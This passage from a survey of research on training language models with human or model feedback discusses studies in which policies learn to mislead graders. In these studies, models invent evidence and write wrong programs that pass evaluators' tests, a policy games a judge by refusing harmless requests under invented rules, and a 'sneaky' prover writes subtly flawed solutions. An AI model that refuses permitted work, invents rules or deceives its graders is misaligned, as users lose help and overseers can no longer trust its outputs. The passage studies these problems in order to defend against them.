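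In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every official test for its problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first watched how people check programs. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 for passing all the official tests.

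People then graded the policy's answers to 250 questions per task, from both before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers graded the reading task, with three minutes per answer and access to the passage. Ten students graded the programming task, with ten minutes per answer and the option to run the program on their own tests. The graders didn't know which version had written an answer, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

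| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) | Mistaken verdicts, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general reward and 18.3 in programming. People were less accurate than chance when judging answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward.

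Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two choices, so the policy must have picked the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument differed. This makes the comparison similar to the fixed-answer experiments in the previous section. The programming comparison is less controlled because two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways.

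The table's other columns suggest that the extra approval came almost entirely from wrong answers. Accepting one more wrong answer raises both approval and the number of mistaken verdicts, while accepting one more correct answer raises approval and removes a mistake. If accuracy stays constant, the rise in wrong answers accepted is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and mistakes, and the rise in correct answers accepted is half their difference. For programming, this gives about 14 more wrong programs accepted per 100 and no more correct ones. People accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more correct one with the general reward, and about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones with the task-specific reward. These are rough estimates because accuracy changed slightly, but all three results fail the swap test by a wide margin.

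Carelessness doesn't explain the result. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes for answers from both before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained policy's answers. The programming task had only ten evaluators, and the increase there just reached statistical significance.

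Wen and colleagues also trained the policy on the ground truth, to see whether the imperfect reward was the cause. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on how clearly the policy explained its answers, and people often answered that they were unsure.

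### How the wrong answers became more convincing

The policy invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was often nonsense or had little to do with the answer, whereas after training it fitted the argument. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained policy supported a wrong choice with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained policy also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which are harder to catch than invented evidence because they are in the text.

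Training also made the policy's arguments more consistent. The untrained policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake obvious. The trained policy defended one answer throughout, which removed a clue that people had been using to reject wrong answers.

In programming, the untrained policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though training had never used them. In one case, only the trained policy's program passed all the evaluator's tests, although it passed just 26.8 per cent of the official tests and the untrained policy's program passed 58.3 per cent. The trained policy also made fewer of the errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

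At the same time, the policy's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled loops and conditions. People who couldn't follow the code ran simple tests instead. The policy had learned to pass such tests because it was rewarded for doing so, which made its wrong programs more convincing.

Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly spotted flawed code from a model trained to write it in response to a trigger, but theirs did little better than chance on their own policy. Perhaps the policy had no recognizable state of "deceiving", but one failed detector is weak evidence of that.

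### A reward model that never saw the story

The reward model that trained the policy did not have access to the story, although the human evaluators did. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll discovered this when they examined the code to build on it, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Both reward models received only the question, the two choices and the policy's response, so they could assess whether an argument sounded right but could not check it against the story.

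The policy also lacked most of each story, because the training code cut it to about 480 tokens, a tenth of its usual length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6 per cent of the training stories and 86.4 per cent of the validation stories as insufficient. These classifications can be wrong, though GPT-4o chose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time when it had the full text.

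A policy in this position can do little better than guess and then defend the guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. Their trained policies chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The opening formula predicts this behaviour. The reward model had no story to check answers against, so it gave little or no reward for choosing the right letter, and the policy could gain only by arguing better.

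They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer text. They also rewrote the prompts and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent before training to about 70 per cent after. The policy was still trained on approval, from a reward model based on general human preferences, but it now learned to answer correctly more often.

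Several things had changed at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran one more version. They hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy again, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the improvement depended on the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts had already eliminated that decline. They didn't test the two separately because each run needed eight large processors for about three days. The new prompts also describe a system for marking quotations that match the story word for word, which may have given the reward model something to check even without the story.

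Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking was absent in this last version, but they define it as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may well have learned to persuade. Accuracy was also roughly flat in Wen and colleagues' main results, but human evaluators showed that the wrong answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so they can't rule out that their last version produced more persuasive arguments.

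### What the dispute settles

In their reply, Wen and colleagues say the flaws in the reward were intentional. A person with limited time can't check every claim against a long text, and a reward model that wasn't given the text was meant to stand in for such a person. They say they never prompted the policy to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They add that common training software shortens long texts, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else.

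Chandna and colleagues answer that Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't read the story either, but could at least rely on verified quotations and, in debates, on an opponent's objections. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions the missing information. That complaint is only partly fair, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the paper doesn't discuss what that omission implies or say that the training code shortened the stories.

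The human results still describe the policies that Wen and colleagues trained. Nobody has repeated the human study, and its evaluators did have the story. An increase of more than 20 points in false positives on the same wrong answers is a large effect, whatever caused the policy to learn those arguments. It shows that rhetoric learned from a reward model can also persuade people who took no part in the training.

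The dispute weakens the claim that standard training produces such rhetoric. Most developers would try to give the policy enough information to answer the question, and in the one setting that Chandna and colleagues corrected, the policy became much more accurate. They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, though it had the same gap.

Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming policy either. Their code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is probably the more robust of the two, since the reward was similar to how people test programs. If a policy earns full marks by passing two easy tests, training does little to make it handle the hard cases.

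Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment shows little about how much that incentive affects policies' behavior in ordinary training.

### Judges that reason before they score

When the grader is a language model, one possible remedy is to have it reason before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares judges that reason with judges that score immediately. The tasks were open-ended requests with no answer key, so the researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used those smaller judges to train policies. The gold-standard judge then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

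The two kinds of small judge had very different effects as rewards, even though they scored about equally well on a fixed set of responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, the largest immediate judge scored 87.8, and two reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3.

Policies trained with immediate judges learned to get almost the maximum score from those judges, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Penalizing drift from the starting model didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a rubric written by the gold-standard judge.

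With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose along with the training scores, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The most successful policy, based on Llama 3.1, had learned to score well by refusing harmless requests, such as one for an essay on the habits of successful people. It claimed that the platform's rules forbade the request, invented rules to match, and praised its own refusal. All 100 responses that the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

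This strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a judge compares each response with one from a baseline model, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing 89.6 per cent of the time. That put a small model ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. The gold-standard judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks, and further changes aimed at this strategy didn't stop it.

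A model can respond to any request with a refusal that has invented rules, so such a refusal is an extreme case of a feature that fails the swap test. Unlike the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study, it probably wouldn't fool many people. The two studies suggest that a model trained on approval learns to exploit whatever weaknesses its grader has, and that language models have some weaknesses that people don't.

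The researchers also trained reasoning judges on only the gold-standard judge's scores, not its written reasoning. The smaller of these agreed with the gold standard almost as well as its counterpart trained on the reasoning (85.1 compared with 85.9). But policies trained with these judges fooled only the judges used in training. The paper treats access to the gold standard's reasoning as essential for a good judge. A less favorable explanation may be that a judge trained to copy another's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, and the same tricks would then fool both. The study can't rule this out, because its gold standard is a model whose scores nobody compared with human judgements or known answers.

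### Higher scores from an unchanged model

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) raised the scores a judge gave to a model's answers without training that model, so it could not have learned any new facts or skills. They trained a second model to write a preamble, a set of instructions placed before the question, and used the judge's score for the resulting answer as the second model's reward.

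The preambles raised three answering models' average scores on open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark by 0.64, 0.35 and 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10. For the model with the largest gain, three judges not used in training also gave higher scores.

Answers with preambles were no better by the available measures. Accuracy on maths and reasoning questions was 45.9 per cent without preambles and 44.2 per cent with them. People who graded one model's answers without knowing how it had produced them gave average ratings of 6.22 and 6.24.

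Maths and reasoning answers gained the most from the preambles, even though the judge had reference answers for those questions. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that layout may be the only reason, since the model with preambles tended to arrange its reasoning in separate paragraphs under explanatory headings. If they are right, presentation affected the judge's scores even when it could compare the result with a known answer. Layout would not affect the score if a program checked only the final number.

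A clearer layout could still have made the answers more legible. To find out, we would need to know how much the scores rose for correct answers and for wrong answers, but Alazraki and colleagues don't report these separately. We can be certain only that the score overstated the improvement.

The inflation would be hard to notice by reading the answers. Annotators who knew about possible attacks on the judge suspected 14 per cent of the answers written with preambles and 12 per cent of ordinary ones. They caught at least 95 per cent of answers with cruder additions, such as an invented book citation or a claim that most people approved of the answer. Automatic filters that look for improbable wording missed 90 per cent of the answers written with preambles.

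### Graders with false beliefs

A grader can also give undeserved credit without being persuaded. If it thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will accept the single word "Sydney". This error comes from a mistaken belief about the subject, which is a separate problem from persuasion and poor legibility. One way to detect it is to remove everything from the answer except the claim. If the grader still accepts the claim, the rhetoric can't be the reason.

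In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what happens to such mistakes in training. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore earned more on average than saying "I don't know" only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

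When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy usually memorized it for that question alone. On training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from the policy it had trained. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. A false belief about one fact gives a policy little that it can apply to other facts.

When the judge rejected most of the answers in a whole category, the policy did start saying "I don't know" to other questions in that category. The training set of 750 questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia, that the Llama policy answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98 per cent of the former-state questions outside the training set that it had previously answered correctly. When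 Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still gave the right capital in 94 per cent of these cases.

To confirm the cause, they copied a less strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The policy refused 5 per cent of the former-state capitals on new questions when all twelve were accepted, and 90 per cent when all twelve were rejected. Its overall accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" answers did not reflect this loss.

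The strict judge's estimates were sometimes close to right. It put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96, but Yue and Vance had set its cut-off so high that it accepted only answers it rated above 0.98. They did this because, at its normal setting, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy learned to answer everything. With the strict cut-off, even the judge's slight uncertainty led the policy to refuse to answer. A majority vote of five equally strict judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, because the judges shared that uncertainty.

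These rejections make correct answers look worse than they are, and rewriting the answers more clearly might not help. The judges saw only a question and a short answer, so they had no reasoning to check. A low true-positive rate can therefore mean the grader doubts the subject, even when the answer is as clear as it could be.

The form of an answer also carried over to new questions. When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This can be useful. One judge's preferences led the Llama policy to answer in full sentences, about twice as long as before, and on one set of questions it corrected a third of the answers it had previously gotten wrong. But a policy can apply a rewarded style whether or not it knows the answer, so empty boasts could spread in the same way. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers and did not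 establish whether doubts about categories also spread when models write at length.

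## Training answers to be checkable

A policy trained only on approval gets the same reward for a convincing wrong answer as for an equally convincing right one. Many training problems have an answer key, which a developer can use to tell the two apart. The simplest approach is to reward correct final answers and ignore the grader. Kirchner and colleagues tried this and got an accurate policy whose solutions people struggled to judge. They then tried *checkability training*, in which a prover learns to write correct solutions that a small verifier accepts, while the verifier learns from deliberate attempts to fool it.

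### One prover in two roles

The experiments used grade-school maths problems with known answers, including 100,000 examples generated with ChatGPT. Kirchner and colleagues split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. Each round of checkability training has four steps.

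1. The prover writes several solutions to each of the verifier's problems. A program compares the final answers with the key, and the researchers keep equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. If V is its score, training raises 1 / (1 + e^−(V_right − V_wrong)), the formula that reward models use for human preferences. A small extra term keeps the scores centred near zero.
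3. The prover trains on its own half of the problems. For each problem it receives a role at random, "helpful" or "sneaky". The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and tells the prover not to point it out. The reward depends on the role, the verifier's score and whether the final answer is right.
4. Both models go back to their starting weights for the next round. The researchers add the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data.

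Only that data carries over from one round to the next. A trick that worked in one round therefore appears in the next round's training data with the label "wrong", and the sneaky prover has to find another.

### Three rewards for the pen answers

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards, which differ in how much weight they give to the verifier's score and to the answer key.

The *signed relative convincingness* reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −V′ when it doesn't.

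The *correctness-gated convincingness* reward is the verifier's score V if the solution suits the role, and −2 if it doesn't. With *convincingness alone*, there are no roles and the reward is V.

Suppose the prover writes the four answers about pens in each role, and the verifier gives them the invented scores below. The scores average 1.

| Answer | V | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Convincingness alone |
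|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked 24 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Worked 54 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Boastful 54 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bare 24 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

If the reward depends only on convincingness, both wrong answers earn more than the bare 24, as they would in ordinary training on approval. The method still differs from ordinary training because it retrains the verifier between rounds on solutions marked against the answer key.

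Both of the other rewards give their highest score to the worked 24 in the helpful role and the worked 54 in the sneaky role, but they rank the remaining answers differently. The signed reward gives a helpful prover −1 for the bare 24 and only −0.5 for the worked 54, so a convincing wrong answer scores higher than an unconvincing right one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this ordering to prioritise convincingness, and found that it helped training converge. The gated reward never ranks a wrong answer above a right one in the helpful role, but in the sneaky role it is positive even for the boastful 54, because any wrong answer avoids the penalty.

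In the next round, the verifier has to score the worked 54 below the worked 24. Because the multiplication is correct in both, the verifier must learn to compare the stated price with the question. The helpful prover is then rewarded for making this comparison easy. In OpenAI's example about the age of Shawna's father, the prover gave Shawna's age as 3² = 9 before checkability training, without explaining where the numbers came from. By the fifth round, it restated each fact from the problem before using it, in sentences such as "It says that Aliya is 3 years old," which a reader can quickly check against the question.

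### What the theorem requires

Kirchner and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of this game leads to completeness and soundness. Let v, between 0 and 1, be the verifier's score for a solution, and let q be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward r(v, q) must meet two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂, and

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

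So a solution that suits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, the reward rises with the verifier's score. The verifier's loss is zero only if its scores match the answer key on the solutions from both roles. The verifier chooses its rule first and the prover then responds as well as it can, so this is a *Stackelberg game*, a game with a leader and a follower. By Theorem 1, when provers can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to an equilibrium of this game.

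One direction of the proof starts from a complete and sound pair. The helpful prover gets the highest possible reward, r(1, 1). The verifier scores every wrong solution 0, so the sneaky prover can't get more than r(0, 1). The verifier's loss is zero. No player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium. A verifier that judged every solution correctly would have zero loss whatever the provers did, so the verifier in the equilibrium must have zero loss too. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a right answer. If the verifier gave one of the helpful prover's right answers less than full marks, its loss would be above zero. If any wrong solution had a score above 0, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it. This is because the sneaky prover's current solution is either wrong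 with a score of 0 or right, which doesn't suit its role. All three cases contradict the assumed equilibrium.

The theorem's assumptions don't all hold in practice, because language models generate text partly at random and can't represent every function, and nobody can guarantee that training neural networks will reach an equilibrium. The theorem also puts no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that already has every correct answer satisfies it, so the theorem doesn't show that a *weak* verifier can become sound.

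The rewards also depart from the theorem's assumptions. Rewarding convincingness alone breaks the first condition because it ignores the role. The signed reward breaks it too, as the bare 24 and the worked 54 in the helpful role show. Only the gated reward meets both conditions, except for the range of its scores, but it gave worse results in training than the signed reward. The theorem explains why a sneaky role might help, but it was a poor guide to choosing the reward.

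### What happened over the rounds

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the baseline policy only for correct final answers, and it became strong at the maths problems. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though often still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The decline was steepest on questions the policy couldn't reliably solve, where a grader is most needed.

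Over the rounds of checkability training under the signed reward, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they had before any of this training. The prover was much better at maths than it had been then, but worse than the baseline policy. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. OpenAI estimates that the method kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the prover's accuracy at 60 per cent and the baseline policy's at 80 per cent.

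The legibility tax may be smaller than that suggests. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, and a model that could do these separately might lose less accuracy. The baseline might also have stayed more legible if the researchers had stopped training it earlier, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

The verifier also became harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained new provers with only the sneaky role or with the convincingness reward, and counted the training steps each needed to find an exploit. For sneaky provers, an exploit meant giving wrong answers 95 per cent of the time and getting verifier scores as high as the helpful prover's right answers did. The number of steps generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's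 size, measured by computing power. Some attacks still succeeded against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4.

In another test, each verifier picked the solution it scored highest from a pool in which half were correct. Later verifiers picked correct solutions more often.

Training went similarly for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, but it was unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeated phrases about "useful notations" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions weren't very legible and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work, and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a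 verifier similar to itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

### Subtler errors and a flawed pilot

Some absurd sneaky solutions scored well early on. One was for a problem in which Alex sold 60 per cent of 120 glasses of lemonade at a charity sale. It discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the family members of women who sell it, but never worked out that 48 glasses were left.

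The error in one round 3 solution was much harder to spot. Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs 50 dollars. The solution divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons from three to four and each person's share from 75 dollars to 100. Every other step was right. Not all late-round errors were this subtle. Another high-scoring solution from round 3 treated November as having 11 days.

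Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of a solution still scored very low, so the flaws were becoming more concentrated.

The human evidence comes from two studies of very different quality. In the main study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, and each saw similar numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. Anyone who accepted every solution would have been right about half the time, so leniency alone can't explain the gains with the helpful prover's solutions. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. They also left out the roughly one-third of problems in each round whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, so people may have judged somewhat different problems at different stages.

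An earlier pilot study used only ten people, who had a minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, and may have improved with practice or become tired.

| Solutions judged | Study | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Main | People became slower and less accurate |
| Helpful prover | Main | People became faster and more accurate |
| Sneaky prover | Pilot | People became less accurate |
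| Convincingness alone | Pilot | No significant change in accuracy |

The paper's abstract presents the decline in accuracy on sneaky solutions as a main finding, but the only human evidence for it is from the pilot, where fatigue could have produced the same pattern. The examples and GPT-4's ratings still make the finding plausible. The null result for convincingness alone is weaker, because fatigue could have hidden a gain, or practice a loss. Training with that reward did make the verifiers more robust in some tests, but there is no evidence that it made solutions easier for people to judge.

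### Approval as evidence

Approval is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers are approved less often than right ones. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the grader accepted 60, and 48 of those (80 per cent) were correct. If the policy learned to write wrong answers that pass as often as right ones, the grader would accept 32 wrong answers along with the 48 correct ones. Only 60 per cent of the accepted answers would then be correct, the same as the policy's overall accuracy, so approval would provide no information. If training the grader against a sneaky prover instead cut its false-positive rate to 5 per cent, 48 of the 50 accepted answers would be correct.

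Checkability training works towards the last of these outcomes by finding wrong answers that pass and training the verifier to reject them. The same wording then stops helping wrong answers, but a right answer can still gain from steps the verifier can check. The sneaky prover makes the swap test part of training by writing the most convincing wrong version it can find.

This evidence is only as strong as the search for deceptive answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares earlier methods by whether their guarantees cover every strategy a prover could use or only the average error over a set of tasks. Kirchner and colleagues' limited set of attacks provides neither guarantee. Self-Proving Models, a method by Amit and colleagues, uses a fixed verifier designed by people and requires it to be sound against every prover. This requirement is much stronger, but it can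 be met only for tasks where somebody can write down a complete checking procedure, and nobody has one for a medical summary.

The training also makes the model good at writing convincing wrong solutions. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so anyone who can run it with the sneaky prompt can ask for such solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky role to produce subtly flawed examples for training critics, which are models that look for mistakes.

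A developer could reduce the risk by training the two roles as separate models and releasing only the helpful one. The researchers had no trouble training separate sneaky provers for their attacks. Separation might also help accuracy. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers suspect this happened because the two roles shared weights. But two separate models might develop more distinct writing styles, which can undermine the verifier's training.

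### When style reveals the role

The helpful prover's solutions are mostly right, and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong. If the two write differently, a verifier can get good results by recognizing which prover wrote a solution.

Suppose the helpful prover always begins with "First" and the sneaky prover always begins with "So". The verifier trains on 50 correct solutions, 48 of them from the helpful prover, and 50 wrong ones, 47 of them from the sneaky prover. A verifier that accepts every solution beginning with "First", without checking any maths, has a true-positive rate of 96 per cent and a false-positive rate of 6 per cent. If the sneaky prover then begins its solutions with "First" too, this verifier will accept all its wrong ones.

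The opening word has the same weakness as the phrase "I am sure" in the discussion of calibrated confidence.

Kirchner and colleagues think this problem explains why the gated reward did badly. They trained a very small model to tell the two provers' solutions apart and measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Under the signed reward, the score neared 100 per cent by the end of the first round but stayed close to 50 throughout the last. Under the gated reward, the provers' solutions remained easy to tell apart throughout training, and the sneaky prover didn't consistently need longer to succeed in later rounds.

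The pen example suggests why the rewards differ. The gated reward rewards a sneaky prover for any wrong answer that scores above zero, even a boast, so the prover can quickly learn to give wrong answers in a distinct style and learn to make them convincing later. Under the signed reward, only the worked 54 gets any reward, and it looks much like the worked 24.

This explanation fits the data but is still a hypothesis. The researchers tuned the mix of training data for the signed reward and reused it for the gated one, so the comparison wasn't quite fair, and they didn't test the gated reward's solutions on people. Their small model is still a useful check. If it can identify the role from superficial features, high verifier accuracy is little evidence that the verifier checks anything.

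Verifiers for mathematical proofs raise a related doubt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that training improved a proof judge, but suggests that the judge may mainly have learned to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and to set a better cut-off for accepting proofs. A missing justification is a fair reason to reject a proof, but a writer can fill the gap with a false one, and a judge that checks only whether a justification is present will accept it.

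### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues proposed separating solving a problem from justifying the answer, and Kim and Lee turned this into a method. They first train a *solver* for correctness alone. A second model, the *translator*, then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check. They call the translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer, which is narrower than being faithful to the reasoning a model actually used. A sneaky translator writes justifications for wrong answers, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

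This also changes the definition of completeness. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct answers, no longer that every answer be correct, so completeness is closer to a perfect true-positive rate. They prove a theorem like Theorem 1, in which equilibria correspond to translators that keep the solver's answer and are complete and sound.

They tested the method on grade-school maths with small models, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as verifier.

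| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Single prover, as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also have kept the solver's accuracy of 57.0 per cent, so the accuracy figures show only that translation did no harm. Kim and Lee did no tests with people, but they report that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing arguments in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

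The comparison with the single prover may also exaggerate the advantage of a translator. The single prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low accuracy. Giving it that space would be a simple way to test this explanation.

Using a translator creates a new problem when the solver is wrong, which happened on 43 per cent of the test problems. If the solver answers 54 to the pen problem, a faithful translator must write a justification for 54. In the theoretical version of the game, its reward rises with the verifier's score, so it has the same task as the sneaky translator. Kim and Lee used a different reward for training. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above its group's average loses reward in proportion to its score, while one that scores below average loses a flat 2 points,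 which is usually the larger penalty. The translator therefore gets the highest reward by making a wrong answer look slightly better than average, whereas a grader would want the mistake to be as visible as possible.

### Training with listeners

Other researchers have replaced the verifier with a *listener*, a model that receives an answer or part of one and responds to it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a listener to teach models when to sound confident. A speaker model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener estimated whether to accept each answer, after a program had removed the answer itself from the text, so that the listener had to go by how confident the speaker sounded. The speaker then trained on pairs of its own answers, with this order of preference:

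- right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
- right but rejected
- wrong but accepted.

Five people then judged answers that a 7-billion-parameter model gave before and after this training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the judges already knew. The rates below come from their counts.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
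| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 0.27 |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 1.10 |

People became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the sample is small. Part of the gain probably came because responses such as "I don't know", which nobody would accept as correct, became far more common. In an automatic test on 1,000 questions, the share of responses without an answer rose from 1 to 25 per cent.

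The trained model signalled certainty with explicit percentages, extra detail and an authoritative tone. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100 per cent confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." That reason gives a grader nothing to check, and a sneaky writer could add a similar one to any answer. This kind of listener training makes an honest model's answers easier to judge, but it does not improve soundness.

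In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut each of a speaker model's reasoning traces after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its lines and had three listener models complete the reasoning from each cut. The speaker earned a point each time a listener reached the speaker's answer, for a maximum of nine. This score resembles the transfer score that Roytburg and colleagues used to measure legibility, but here it serves as a reward.

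The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. As with the transfer score, a false first line that everybody follows scores as well as a true one, so the worked answer of 54 could earn all nine points.

Used alone, the listener reward lowered average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks by 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for another, which looks like another legibility tax. Adding a reward for correct answers to the same training didn't solve the problem because the two rewards interfered with each other. Sivakumaran and colleagues got better results by adding a separate second stage, in which they trained each model on correct final answers and left the words of its reasoning out of the calculation. Average accuracy ended 1.8 and 1.5 points above that of the original models.

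They were mainly interested in whether reasoning is faithful. One of their tests gives the model a hint and, if its answer changes, checks whether its explanation mentions the hint. The share of explanations that did so rose by about 2.5 points. They also report a gain in legibility, but they measured readability, as rated by another model. The average rating rose from about 93 to 94 out of 100 for the one model they tested this way, which is weak evidence of whether a grader would catch more errors.

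### Proof writers and proof graders

Mathematical proofs often have no final answer for a program to check, so training a proof writer requires a grader that can judge the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training the writer and the grader, much as Kirchner and colleagues did, but without a sneaky role.

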